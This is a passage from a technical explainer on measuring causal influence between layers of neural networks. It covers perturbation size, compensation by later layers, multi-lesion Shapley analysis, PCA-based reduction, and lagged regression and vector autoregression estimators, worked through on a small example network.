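Adding more noise makes an unpaired slope estimate more precise. With 100 runs, the standard error of the estimated slope of 0.8 is about 0.06 without added noise and 0.015 with noise of variance 16. But strong noise can change which principal components a later dimensionality reduction keeps, and the slope stays at 0.8 under strong noise only because the example network is linear.

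### Effective information

An early measure of influence between layers used as much noise as possible. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, defined the effective information from layer $L_1$ to layer $L_2$ as

$$EI = I(L_1, L_2) \mid \mathrm{do}(L_1 = H^{\max})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one layer's state gives about the other's, and $H^{\max}$ is the distribution with maximum entropy. To calculate the measure, they divided the range of each unit into equal bins, set the units of $L_1$ to independent random values, each equally likely to fall in any bin, and recorded $L_2$. Because these random values replace $L_1$'s own activation, any information the two layers share must come from them, which makes the measure causal.

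Effective information equals sensitivity minus degeneracy. Sensitivity is the sum of the information each connection carries when measured alone. Degeneracy is the information lost because several units act on the same target and the target's state does not reveal which of them changed. For a single connection into a sigmoid unit, whose output levels off at 0 and 1, effective information peaks at a weight of about 2.72 and then falls. Larger weights push most outputs close to 0 or 1, so the largest weight is not always the most influential.

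During training, effective information changed most when the loss fell most steeply, and it stayed roughly flat once the networks began to overfit. The networks were tiny. The one for handwritten digits had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units, and Marrow and colleagues shrank the images to 5 by 5 pixels and dropped half the digits to make the calculation feasible. Each measurement still took 10 million noise samples. The method requires far too much computation to use on a transformer layer with thousands of units.

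Mutual information depends on the perturbation in the same way as correlation. If all the noise in the example network is normally distributed, $a_2$ and $b$ share 0.74 bits in ordinary runs and 2.48 bits after the researcher adds noise of variance 16. Effective information avoids this by fixing the distribution in advance, though its value still depends on the number of bins. Fixing the distribution also means averaging over states the layer may never enter. Marrow and colleagues count this as an advantage because they wanted to know how a network handles unfamiliar data, but it is a drawback for mapping how layers influence each other when the network processes ordinary inputs.

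### How large a push should be

A small push measures the local slope, the rate at which other layers change near the network's actual activation, while a large push measures the average slope over a wider range, which may include activations the network never produces. Suppose $b$ depended on $a_2$ through the curve $\tanh(0.8\,a_2)$, which is almost straight near zero and levels off at 1. Starting from zero, a push of 0.1 raises $b$ by 0.08, or 0.8 per unit. A push of 4, the standard deviation of the noise above, raises $b$ by almost 1, or 0.25 per unit. In ordinary runs $a_2$ has a standard deviation of 1 and would almost never reach 4.

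*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* tested how far the local slope can predict the effect of larger pushes. Let $f(h)$ be the output distribution that the rest of the network computes from activation $h$. The observed effect of a push is the difference between $f(h + \alpha v)$ and $f(h)$, and the paper measured its size by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The prediction uses only slopes taken at $h$:

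$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top G_h v$$

The matrix $G_h$ combines the slopes of the output scores with the probabilities of the tokens. If the prediction holds, doubling the strength $\alpha$ quadruples the divergence. The test used 64 random directions and 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128, and the predicted values closely tracked the observed ones in all four models. But most random directions barely affect the output, so the agreement may not extend to equally large perturbations in directions that affect it more.

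The same paper shows that pushes stop being informative when they are so strong that the model no longer writes normal text. As long as a judge model rated the text as fluent (at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), about 94.5% of the probability that a push added went to tokens already among the model's top 2.5%. Pushes made other tokens much more likely only at strengths of 10 or more, where fluency was below 0.6.

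For a layer graph, the responses of other layers matter more than the output. Jaca and colleagues measured them by perturbing the embedding of one token in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the response grew as the size of the perturbation to the power $0.993 \pm 0.007$, which is consistent with exact proportionality. Below a certain perturbation size, the response stopped shrinking because the model stored its numbers in a 16-bit format, and rounding errors of about 0.0005 masked the effect. The usable range therefore has a lower limit as well as an upper one. Repeating some runs with half the perturbation is an easy way to check that they are within this range, since the response should also halve.

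### How a push grows and shrinks

Jaca and colleagues found that a perturbation grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. They think the final shrinking reflects the model converging on a next token.

To find out which parts of a layer were responsible, they calculated the slopes of each part separately. The MLP amplified a random push on average in all but the first few layers, and attention could amplify one at every layer. Normalization, which rescales the activation before each block reads it, works against this. For an activation $x$ with root-mean-square size $S$, its matrix of slopes is

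$$\frac{1}{S}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right)$$

The bracket removes the part of the perturbation that points along $x$, and dividing by $S$ shrinks the rest when the activation is large. A perturbation that only lengthens the activation therefore doesn't change the normalized input to the next block, which fits Haim and McNamee's finding that changes in length hardly affected the answer. The residual stream still carries the whole perturbation forward unchanged.

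This matters when a researcher compares arrows. A push at layer 2 can produce a larger response at layer 10 than an equal push at layer 28 produces at layer 30, simply because early layers amplify more. Dividing each response by the usual variation of the layer where it appears makes the responses easier to compare, but does not remove the effect of depth.

### Removal and replacement also have a size

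With noise or a chosen direction, the researcher sets the size of the push. With removal or replacement, the data set it, and Ahmad and colleagues worked out how. Take a neuron with activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its opposite. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then amounts to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

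A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 swaps in the value from the opposite statement.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles it, and a dose of 2 on the false statement, which doubles the signal without reversing it. Neither dose removes the signal. If the two activations were 3 and 2, setting the neuron to zero would be a dose of −5 on the true statement. Replacing the activation with its average comes closer to removing the signal overall, but it also overshoots on pairs whose activations are close. Two studies that report removing the same component can therefore perturb it quite differently.

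### Compensation by later layers

Even a perturbation of the right size can appear to have no effect if later layers counteract it. Suppose layer A in the example network also acted on C directly, with a coefficient of −0.3 and a lag of two steps. The path through B would still contribute 0.4, so the two strong paths would mostly cancel, and the total effect of $a_2$ on $c$ would be only 0.1.

Language models show the Hydra effect, in which later layers partly compensate for a deleted one. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn that ranking components by their total effect does not fully reflect the structure of the intact network. Lad and colleagues found that models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions after losing a layer or having two neighbouring layers swapped, and that they were especially robust to changes in the middle layers. Likewise, deletion alone cannot show whether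 the middle layers do little, several of them do similar work, or later layers make up for the loss.

Rushing and Nanda studied this self-repair in 2024 and concluded that it is noisy and probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. They set these core neurons to a series of doses and measured how much each of 81 later units supported the correct answer. Within the normal range, from −1 to 1, a straight line fitted most units:

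$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$E_r$ is the support from unit $r$, and $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of that support that does not depend on the core. The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 units. It was negative for 52 of these, and Ahmad and colleagues call those 52 units counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The responses leveled off beyond a full reversal.

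On this account, the counterweights oppose the core neurons in every ordinary run, and the opposition weakens when the core's signal does, so nothing new switches on when a component is removed. That would make a causal graph easier to estimate. Small perturbations can measure a constant negative slope like any other influence, whereas no single slope describes a backup that activates only after damage.

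The claim that this explains self-repair in general goes beyond the evidence. The main experiments covered one task and one token position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, seven of ten attention heads, all of them counterweights, followed the line, so the other three need another explanation.

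Neighbouring layers also oppose each other in an unperturbed network. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the vectors from adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. If two such vectors are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this pattern. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

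A negative similarity alone does not prove that one layer reacts to the other, since both respond to the same text. Patrawala and colleagues therefore intervened on the earlier layer and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's contribution. It cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced a smaller number of others.

Recording each layer's output separately can reveal an influence that measuring the residual stream would miss. Suppose a perturbation adds 1 to the stream in some direction and the next layer responds by adding −1. The two changes cancel, so the stream after that layer is unchanged, even though the layer's own output has changed by as much as the perturbation.

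### Disturbing one element or several

Because of compensation, disturbing elements one at a time may not be enough. Fakhar and Hilgetag tested this in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022, first posted in 2021), using a network small enough to check thoroughly. It had 19 neurons and played the arcade game Space Invaders, scoring 337 on average compared with 148 for random moves. The researchers lesioned (disabled) every neuron and every connection, first one at a time and then in many combinations.

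Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections did almost no harm, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. Neuron 0 stands for "no action". An input neuron labeled −4 excites it, and its self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes so active that the player mostly stands still. Removing the input from −4 as well keeps neuron 0 quiet, and the player performs normally again.

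Fakhar and Hilgetag combined the results of many lesions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005) describes how to apply it to lesions, treating the intact elements as a coalition and the system's performance as its payoff. An element's Shapley value is the change in performance when it joins the coalition, averaged over every order in which the elements could join.

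In a simplified example with just the two connections, the score is 1 if the player moves and 0 if it freezes. The player freezes only when the input from −4 is present and the self-connection is missing.

| Joins first | Change from the self-connection | Change from the input |
|---|---|---|
| Self-connection | 0 | 0 |
| Input from −4 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Removing only the input changes nothing, so single lesions make it look irrelevant. But its Shapley value is negative because it does harm when the self-connection is absent. In the full network, Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same signs for the two connections. They also found that neuron 0 ranked as the most important, although removing it had seemed harmless.

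The number of combinations doubles with every element, so 32 layers have about 4.3 billion. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore sampled 1,000 orders. Harradon and colleagues also perturbed several elements at once by switching off channels at random. Combined perturbations are also useful for a layer graph, because perturbing layer A alone does not show whether layer B affects layer C.

Fakhar and Hilgetag measured contributions to the game score but note that the influence of one neuron on another remained unknown. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* (2025) applies the method to that question, again with the paired design. It takes each node of a simulated brain network in turn as the target and lesions combinations of the other nodes. At every time step, it subtracts the target's activity in the lesioned run from its activity in the intact run.

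## Reducing each layer's response to a few principal components

For every input, the perturbation runs produce one response per layer, with one number per unit. Llama 3.1 8B, the model studied in *Transformer Dynamics*, has 4,096 units per layer, so fully describing how one layer affects another would take almost 17 million coefficients, one for each pair of units. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the units with a small number of directions. With 20 per layer, 400 coefficients are enough.

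### The calculation

PCA starts from $n$ recorded vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with one entry per unit.

1. Centre the data: subtract the mean vector $\bar{x}$ from every $x_i$.
2. Form the covariance matrix $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and its other entries hold the covariances between pairs of units.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $S$, the directions $u$ for which $Su = \lambda u$. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of the data along $u$. Sort the eigenvectors by $\lambda$ and put the first $k$ side by side in a matrix $U$.
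4. Project: $z_i = U^\top (x_i - \bar{x})$.

The rest of the analysis uses the $k$ numbers in $z_i$ in place of the layer's full activation. The formula $\bar{x} + U z_i$ converts them back into an approximate activation. No other $k$ directions give a smaller total squared error, but the reduction discards any variation outside these directions.

In the example network, layer A has mean zero and its two units are independent, so $S$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each principal component is therefore a single unit. The first is $a_1$, which accounts for $9/(9+1) = 90\%$ of the variance. If the activation is $(3, 0.5)$, keeping one component reduces it to the number 3, which converts back to $(3, 0)$.

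### Activations or responses

A researcher can run PCA on a layer's ordinary activations or on its responses, and the two can give very different components. Suppose layer B had a second unit, $b_2$, with variance 9, that depends on the input but not on A. The first component of B's activations would be $b_2$, with 90% of the variance. If the researcher then adds noise of variance 16 to each unit of A and subtracts B's activations in the unperturbed run, the response of $b_2$ is zero and the response of $b$ has variance $0.64 \times 16 = 10.24$, so the first component of B's responses is $b$, with all of the variance.

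Fitting PCA to responses works well for a layer that receives the perturbation from elsewhere. It doesn't help with the perturbed layer, whose response is just the noise that the researcher added. If that noise is equally strong in every direction, PCA returns arbitrary components. A layer in the middle of a graph both receives perturbations and is perturbed itself, so the components that respond most to earlier layers may not be the ones that affect later layers.

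Centring can erase the response when the perturbation is the same every time. If the researcher always raises $a_2$ by 1, the response of $b$ is always 0.8. Subtracting the mean then leaves only zeros, so there is no variation for PCA to extract. Raising and lowering $a_2$ by 1 equally often avoids this, because the responses are then 0.8 and −0.8 and their mean is zero.

### One basis per layer or one for the whole network

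*Transformer Dynamics* fits one set of components to the whole network. It records the residual stream at 64 points, two per layer, for 1,000 texts, and pools all the vectors before centring. Every layer then has the same axes, so the paper can plot an activation's path through the network as one curve.

Pooling causes two problems for a layer graph. First, differences between the layers' average activations count as variance, although they don't show how any layer responds. Second, layers with large activations dominate the result, because variance grows with the square of activation size. If activations in a late layer are ten times as large as in an early one, they count a hundred times as much. *Transformer Dynamics* reports that later layers need fewer components to reach the same share of variance. The pooled fit may explain part of this, since the activations also grew with depth.

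*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a separate mean and set of components for each layer. This suits a layer graph better and is the only option when layers differ in width. The axes are then not comparable across layers, because component 1 of layer 4 and component 1 of layer 9 can be unrelated directions, and the sign of each is arbitrary. A regression from one layer to another can account for both differences. Researchers should compute whichever basis they choose from the training runs alone, as Dai and colleagues do, so that the held-out interventions remain a fair test.

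### Scaling and very large units

PCA depends on the scale of each unit's response. Dividing each of layer A's two units by its standard deviation gives both a variance of 1, so each holds half of the total and a rule that keeps 90% of the variance keeps both. But standardizing also amplifies units that hardly vary, including any whose variation is mostly rounding error.

A few units with very high variance can dominate the principal components. If one unit in a layer of 1,000 has a variance of 10,000 and the others have a variance of 1, that unit accounts for 91% of the total variance when the units are independent. Rare extreme values have a similar effect. A single value 100 standard deviations from the mean, among 10,000 samples, roughly doubles its unit's variance.

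Standardizing keeps large units from dominating the principal components, but it also makes the components depend on the choice of axes. This is a problem in the residual stream, where the individual units are not special axes. Standardizing the same data along rotated axes would give different components, because the standard deviations would differ. Running the analysis with and without the largest units is an easy way to check whether they determine the graph.

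### How many components to keep

The simplest way to choose the number of components, $k$, is to add components until they explain a set share of the variance, often 90%. Another is to shuffle each unit's values across the samples, separately for each unit, and keep the components with more variance than the shuffled data produce. Shuffling preserves each unit's variance but destroys the correlations between units. A third is to predict some quantity from the first $k$ components and raise $k$ until predictions on held-out inputs stop improving.

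The rules give different results for layer A. Its units are independent, so shuffling changes nothing and no component stands out. When the target for held-out prediction is $b$ one step later, the first component, $a_1$, explains none of the target's variance, and adding $a_2$ raises the share explained to 64%.

| Rule | Ordinary activations of A | With noise of variance 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the variance | Keeps $a_1$ only | Keeps both |
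| More variance than shuffled data | Keeps neither | Keeps neither |
| Held-out prediction of $b$ | Keeps both | Keeps both |

Only held-out prediction uses another layer. Its result depends on the target, and on real data it can also depend on depth. Dai and colleagues gave a language model, Qwen-3-1.7B, sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between states an observer cannot see and emits a symbol at each step. The best possible prediction of the next symbol uses a belief, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

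For a model with three states, they predicted this belief from the components of each layer. With nine of the 2,048 components, the prediction was good in the early and late layers but worse in between. With 243, it was nearly perfect from layer 1 onward. The belief had moved into smaller components in the middle layers, so an analysis limited to nine components could wrongly suggest that it disappears there and comes back later.

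### Variance is not influence

PCA ranks directions by variance, and a direction can have high variance without affecting anything. In the example network, the 90% rule keeps $a_1$, which has no effect on B, and drops $a_2$, the only unit in A that affects B. Changes in $a_2$ then don't appear in the compressed record of A, so no later step can recover the arrow from A to B. A discarded component can also create false arrows between the remaining layers, as described in the section on causal reading.

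Adding noise helps in this case. With variance 16 added to both units, their variances become 25 and 17, or 59.5% and 40.5% of the total, so the 90% rule now keeps both. In a wide layer, though, equal noise adds the same variance to every direction. If the noise is much stronger than the ordinary variation in a layer of 768 units, the 90% rule keeps about 690 components, so the layer is barely compressed.

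Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, tested what small principal components do. They trained a recurrent network of 512 units to move along a simulated track and stop in a reward zone. A cue marked the zone on half the trials, and on the rest the network had to estimate its position from its speed. At each time step, they converted the network's activity into principal components, clamped some of them to chosen values, and converted the result back into unit activity.

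The largest components did control behaviour. The first two varied with position on the track. When Hawes and Nolan clamped both to their values at places far from the reward zone, the network never stopped. When they clamped both to their values at the zone or just before it, the network stopped everywhere.

But components that explained little of the variance also mattered. The sixth explained 4.1%, and clamping it to zero cut performance on uncued trials by 93%. The network's activity stayed within its normal range, so the drop did not occur simply because the clamp pushed the network into an unfamiliar state. Keeping the first four components was enough to track position, but the network needed 15 to earn more than 99% of the rewards, and more than 35 when the speeds differed from those in training. The third component, which carried speed, appeared important only at the new speeds, so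 testing on familiar inputs alone would have made it look dispensable.

The researchers traced part of this to error correction. A sudden change in speed briefly distorted the network's estimate of its position, and the network corrected the estimate one step later. When the researchers kept only the two strongest patterns in the weight matrix, the correction failed. The weaker patterns therefore affect the main components even though they contribute little variance, so selecting components by variance would remove these causes.

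Hawes and Nolan also compared selecting single units by their loading, which is their weight in a principal component, with selecting them by how far the stopping position shifted when each was silenced. They could move the stopping point predictably by changing fewer than 2% of the units when they chose them by effect, but had to change more when they chose them by loading. Choosing units by their effect on stopping naturally favors that method in a test of stopping, but the result still suggests that loadings are a poor guide to influence. Much of the detail comes from one representative network, though clamping had similar effects in 92 trained networks that differed in size and design.

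### What a few components can do

There is also good evidence that a few components can be enough to change a model's output. Dai and colleagues ran their model on one sequence of symbols and replaced the top components of a layer's activation with values from another sequence:

$$x \leftarrow \bar{x} + UU^\top (x' - \bar{x}) + (I - UU^\top)(x - \bar{x})$$

Here $x$ is the original activation, $x'$ is the activation from the other sequence, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The middle term adds the top components of $x'$, and the last term keeps the remaining components of $x$. For four-state hidden Markov models, replacing eight of the 2,048 components moved the prediction toward the one appropriate for the other sequence.

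In some cases, the components predicted the belief well, but replacing them did not change the output. One case was the first three layers on sequences that require a long memory. Even replacing the entire activation there had no effect, possibly because the replacement affected only one token position and later layers could still collect the same information from earlier positions. The other case was a different model, OLMo-2-1B, where replacement failed completely. Dai and colleagues use PCA to restrict their analysis to features that the model uses, but these cases show that high variance does not guarantee use, so the intervention is needed to establish it.

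*Transformer Dynamics* offers weaker support for working with two components. For one prompt, it moved the activation to points on a grid in the plane of the first two components. After moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, the path tended to return toward its usual course, but after moves at layers 0 and 31, it often ended far away. The paper interprets the returns as self-correction. However, the replacement activation was $\bar{x} + Uz$, which also set the other 4,094 components to their averages, so the experiment did not test a move in the plane alone. A return within the plane also does not show that the rest of the activation recovered. The paper cautions that such jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes.

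Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, used components only to find a pattern. In networks trained to solve mazes and play simple games, the hidden states formed closed loops when projected onto a few components, and returned to the loops after a disturbance. To confirm the pattern, they measured how quickly two nearby runs converged in the joint state of network and environment, so the result does not depend on what the projection left out.

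When a layer graph is estimated from perturbations using only a few principal components per layer, an arrow that appears can be a real influence. A missing arrow is weaker evidence, because the influence may run through a discarded component.

### Counting directions by their effect

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, replace variance with influence in the definition of a layer's dimension. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of slopes of the model's output scores with respect to the layer's activation on input $x$. Averaging over inputs gives

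$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right]$$

This matrix takes the place of the covariance matrix. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is now a direction in which a small push changes the output a lot. Causal dimensionality is the effective rank of $\Sigma$,

$$\kappa = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is each eigenvalue's share of the total. Ten equal eigenvalues give $\kappa = 10$, and one dominant eigenvalue gives a value near 1. In the example network, if $b$ is the output, the slopes with respect to $a_1$ and $a_2$ are 0 and 0.8. Then $\Sigma$ has 0 and 0.64 on its diagonal, $\kappa$ is 1, and the one direction that counts is $a_2$, which PCA ranks last.

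Calculating $\Sigma$ exactly for a large model takes thousands of passes per input, so Sarkar and Deka estimated $\kappa$ with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary, only a few of which are active on any one input. They used dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. Over this range, the number of features that fired grew 15.6-fold, but the number whose estimated effect on the output exceeded a fixed cut-off grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. A curve fitted to this second count for the larger dictionaries leveled off at about 1,990, which they take as $\kappa$.

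The gap between features that fire and features that matter is much better supported than the value of $\kappa$. The 95% interval for the 4.35-fold growth is 3.86 to 4.91, while the interval for $\kappa$ is 545 to 5,130, which extends well past the layer's 2,304 dimensions. But the gap still depends on the cut-off. Sarkar and Deka had specified in advance that growth should stay below tenfold at four of five cut-offs, and it did so at only three. They report this as a failure and attribute it to noise at the two loosest cut-offs. In a toy model with 50 known causal directions, their dictionaries recovered none, so the number of features can't be taken as the number of causal directions.

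An estimate of 1,990 also seems to conflict with *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, which found the output's sensitivity concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions. One reason is that the two use different measures and models. Another may be that the sensitive directions change with context, so each text uses few of them but a large collection of texts uses many. If so, a graph for one narrow task needs far fewer components than a graph for general text, which is consistent with eight components being enough for Dai and colleagues' synthetic sequences.

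Sparse autoencoder features could serve as graph nodes in place of principal components. They are often easier to name, but they outnumber the units, so they do not reduce the dimensionality until the researcher selects some of them. Selecting features by their effect works if the inputs suit the task being studied. Sarkar and Deka ranked a small model's features by estimated effect on prompts about subject–verb agreement, and the top 5% included 55 of the 56 features that earlier work had linked to that task. When they used general text instead, recall of the same features fell to 4%.

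### Rotating the components

Each principal component usually mixes many units, and when several components have similar variance, the mixture is partly arbitrary. Varimax rotation turns the retained components within the space they span to maximize the variance of the squared loadings, so that each component loads heavily on a few units and hardly at all on the rest.

In layer A, for example, responses vary equally in all directions under equal noise, so PCA could return $(a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a_1 - a_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Both would appear to influence $b$, with slopes of about 0.57 and −0.57. All the squared loadings are 0.5, so their variance is zero. Varimax rotates the pair back to $a_1$ and $a_2$, whose squared loadings are 1 and 0, and only $a_2$ then affects $b$.

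Rotation matters most when the nodes of the graph are components, as in He and Toyoizumi's work. If each node is a whole layer and all its components enter the estimate together, an ordinary regression gives the same fit before and after rotation. Rotation also cannot recover anything that PCA has discarded, and it cannot be applied if the 90% rule has left only $a_1$.

Climate scientists use Varimax to group measurements from thousands of grid points into regions. Varimax-PCMCI then uses PCMCI, which the next section describes, to find lagged causal links between the regions. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) compares Varimax-PCMCI with its own method, CDSD, which learns the hidden variables and the graph between them at the same time. CDSD assumes that each measured variable depends on only one hidden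 variable, as when every grid point belongs to one region.

Their simulations typically had 100 measured variables, 10 hidden ones and 5,000 time steps, and they repeated each experiment 100 times.

| Influence between hidden variables | Measurement of hidden variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Both recovered the hidden variables. Varimax-PCMCI usually had slightly fewer wrong arrows |
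| Nonlinear | Linear | CDSD tended to have slightly more wrong arrows, but Varimax-PCMCI took over 24 hours on the larger datasets |
| Linear | Nonlinear | Varimax-PCMCI failed to recover the hidden variables or the graph. CDSD did much better |

In the fully linear case, Varimax-PCMCI did worse than CDSD when the graph was dense or the lags were long. PCA needed the Varimax step to recover the hidden variables, even with linear influences. The method failed in the last row because PCA and Varimax are both linear and cannot undo a nonlinear measurement.

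The comparison favours CDSD in one respect, because Brouillard and colleagues generated all the data from its assumption that each measurement depends on only one hidden variable. Both methods also received the correct number of hidden variables and the correct maximum lag, which nobody knows for a real network. The one-variable assumption makes sense for a map but is much less plausible for a neural network. In Hawes and Nolan's networks, most units contributed to several components, and single units typically responded to both position and speed.

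### Choosing directions by what they predict

Instead of compressing first and looking for influence afterwards, a researcher can look for the directions that predict another layer best. Granger PCA is one name for this idea. *Learning latent causal relationships in multiple time series* (2022) gives a version that forms two weighted sums of the recorded variables, $y = w^\top x$ and $z = v^\top x$, and chooses the weights to maximize

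$$\mathcal{G}_{y \to z} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_f^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_r^2]}$$

Here $\epsilon_r$ is the error when a regression predicts $z$ from its own past, and $\epsilon_f$ is the error when the regression also uses the past of $y$. The measure is 0 if adding the past of $y$ does not improve the prediction and 1 if it makes the prediction perfect.

For a layer graph, $y$ would come from one layer and $z$ from another. In the example network, $b$ has variance 1 and its own past does not help to predict it. Adding the past of $a_2$ reduces the error variance to 0.36, so $\mathcal{G}$ is 0.64. Adding the past of $a_1$ instead leaves $\mathcal{G}$ at 0. The search therefore selects $a_2$, although $a_2$ accounts for only a tenth of the variance in A.

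Canonical correlation analysis is a closely related method. It finds a weighted sum of each of two sets of variables so that the two sums are as correlated as possible, then finds further pairs of sums in the same way. *Causal Patterns* (2017) calculates Granger causality with a partial version, which first removes what the target's own past explains. From A to B, the single canonical correlation is 0.8, which gives the same error ratio as before, $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$.

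Canonical correlation, like any correlation, does not measure the size of an effect. In paired perturbation data from a linear network, it would be as high for an effect of 0.001 as for one of 0.8.

All these searches can also find influence where there is none. Layers that share an input can predict each other, so the searches need perturbation data as much as PCA does. They can also overfit because they adjust many weights. With 4,096 units in a layer and 1,000 runs, some weighted sum of the units will usually fit any target perfectly by chance. To guard against this, the researcher can choose the directions on one set of runs and measure the influence on another. Reducing each layer with PCA before the search also limits the risk, but it may discard a direction like $a_2$.

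## Estimating which layer influences which, and after what delay

After reducing each layer to a few numbers per step, the researcher can estimate which layers influence which, and after what delay. The estimators differ mainly in what they hold fixed when comparing two layers, which determines whether they give a total or a direct effect.

### Regression on the known perturbation

The simplest estimator uses only what the researcher added and how the other layers responded. Let $\delta(t)$ be the perturbation of layer A at step $t$, $r_j(t)$ the response of layer $j$, and $L$ the longest lag considered. The model is

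$$r_j(t) = \sum_{\tau=0}^{L} T_{j,\tau}\,\delta(t-\tau) + \text{error}$$

The coefficient $T_{j,\tau}$ is the total effect of A on layer $j$ after $\tau$ steps. The regression doesn't need to include any other layer, because the researcher drew $\delta$ at random, so nothing in the network could have influenced it. If the researcher adds noise to $a_2$ in the example network, the regression gives 0.8 for $b$ at lag 1, 0.4 for $c$ at lag 2, and zero everywhere else.

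The noise should be independent from one step to the next. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.5, for example, fitting a separate regression for each lag gives $b$ a coefficient of 0.4 at lag 0, 0.8 at lag 1 and 0.4 at lag 2, and the coefficients at lags 0 and 2 are false. Fitting all the lags in one regression removes the false coefficients but makes the estimates less precise.

A researcher who has perturbed every layer can work out direct effects from the total ones. Let $T_\tau$ be the matrix of total effects at lag $\tau$. If every influence takes at least one step, a change has no time to pass through a third layer at lag 1, so the effects in $T_1$ are all direct. At lag 2, the direct effects in a linear network are $T_2 - T_1 T_1$, the total effects minus the effects of all two-step paths. The direct effect of $a_2$ on $c$ at this lag is $0.4 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0$. Each subtraction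 carries over errors from earlier estimates, so at longer lags it is usually better to fit all the direct effects together.

### Vector autoregression

A vector autoregression does this. Let $x_t$ be the components of all the layers at step $t$, stacked into one long vector. The model predicts it from its own past:

$$x_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{L} A_\tau\, x_{t-\tau} + \epsilon_t$$

The entry in row $i$, column $j$ of $A_\tau$ is the change in component $i$ that occurs $\tau$ steps after a one-unit change in component $j$, with all other recorded past values held fixed. If the model includes everything relevant, this change is the direct effect of component $j$ on component $i$.

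In the example network, $a_2$ has a correlation of 0.4 with $c$ two steps later. It also has a correlation of 0.8 with $b$ one step later, and $b$ has a correlation of 0.5 with $c$ one step after that. All three variables have variance 1, so when both $a_2(t-2)$ and $b(t-1)$ predict $c(t)$, their coefficients are

$$a_2: \frac{0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.8^2} = 0 \qquad\quad b: \frac{0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.5$$

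The influence of $a_2$ disappears once the model includes $b$, while $b$ keeps its full effect.

Including $a_2$ makes the estimate of $b$'s coefficient less precise, even though $a_2$'s own coefficient is zero. With 100 samples, the standard error for $b$ is about 0.09 when $b$ is the only predictor and 0.14 with $a_2$ included, because the two are strongly correlated and only the variation in $b$ that $a_2$ does not explain helps estimate $b$'s coefficient. Perturbing B directly increases that variation. Adding noise of variance 16 to $b$ reduces the standard error to 0.02.

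In paired data, the researcher must perturb B as well as A to separate the effects of $b$ and $a_2$ on $c$. If they perturb only A and subtract the unperturbed run, the response of $b$ is exactly 0.8 times the perturbation and the response of $c$ is exactly 0.4 times it. Coefficients of 0.5 for $b$ and 0 for $a_2$ then fit the response of $c$ perfectly, but so do coefficients of 0 for $b$ and 0.4 for $a_2$. Subtracting the unperturbed run makes total effects easy to measure, but it also removes the independent variation in B needed to distinguish these two fits. Adding independent noise to both layers restores that variation.

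The other difficulty is the number of coefficients. With 20 components from each of 32 layers, $x_t$ has 640 entries, so predicting a single component from five lags requires 3,200 coefficients. Holding $A_\tau$ constant is also a simplification. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, argues that a transformer is itself a nonlinear vector autoregression whose coefficients vary over time. If so, a fitted matrix would be an average over the texts in the sample.

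### The Granger test

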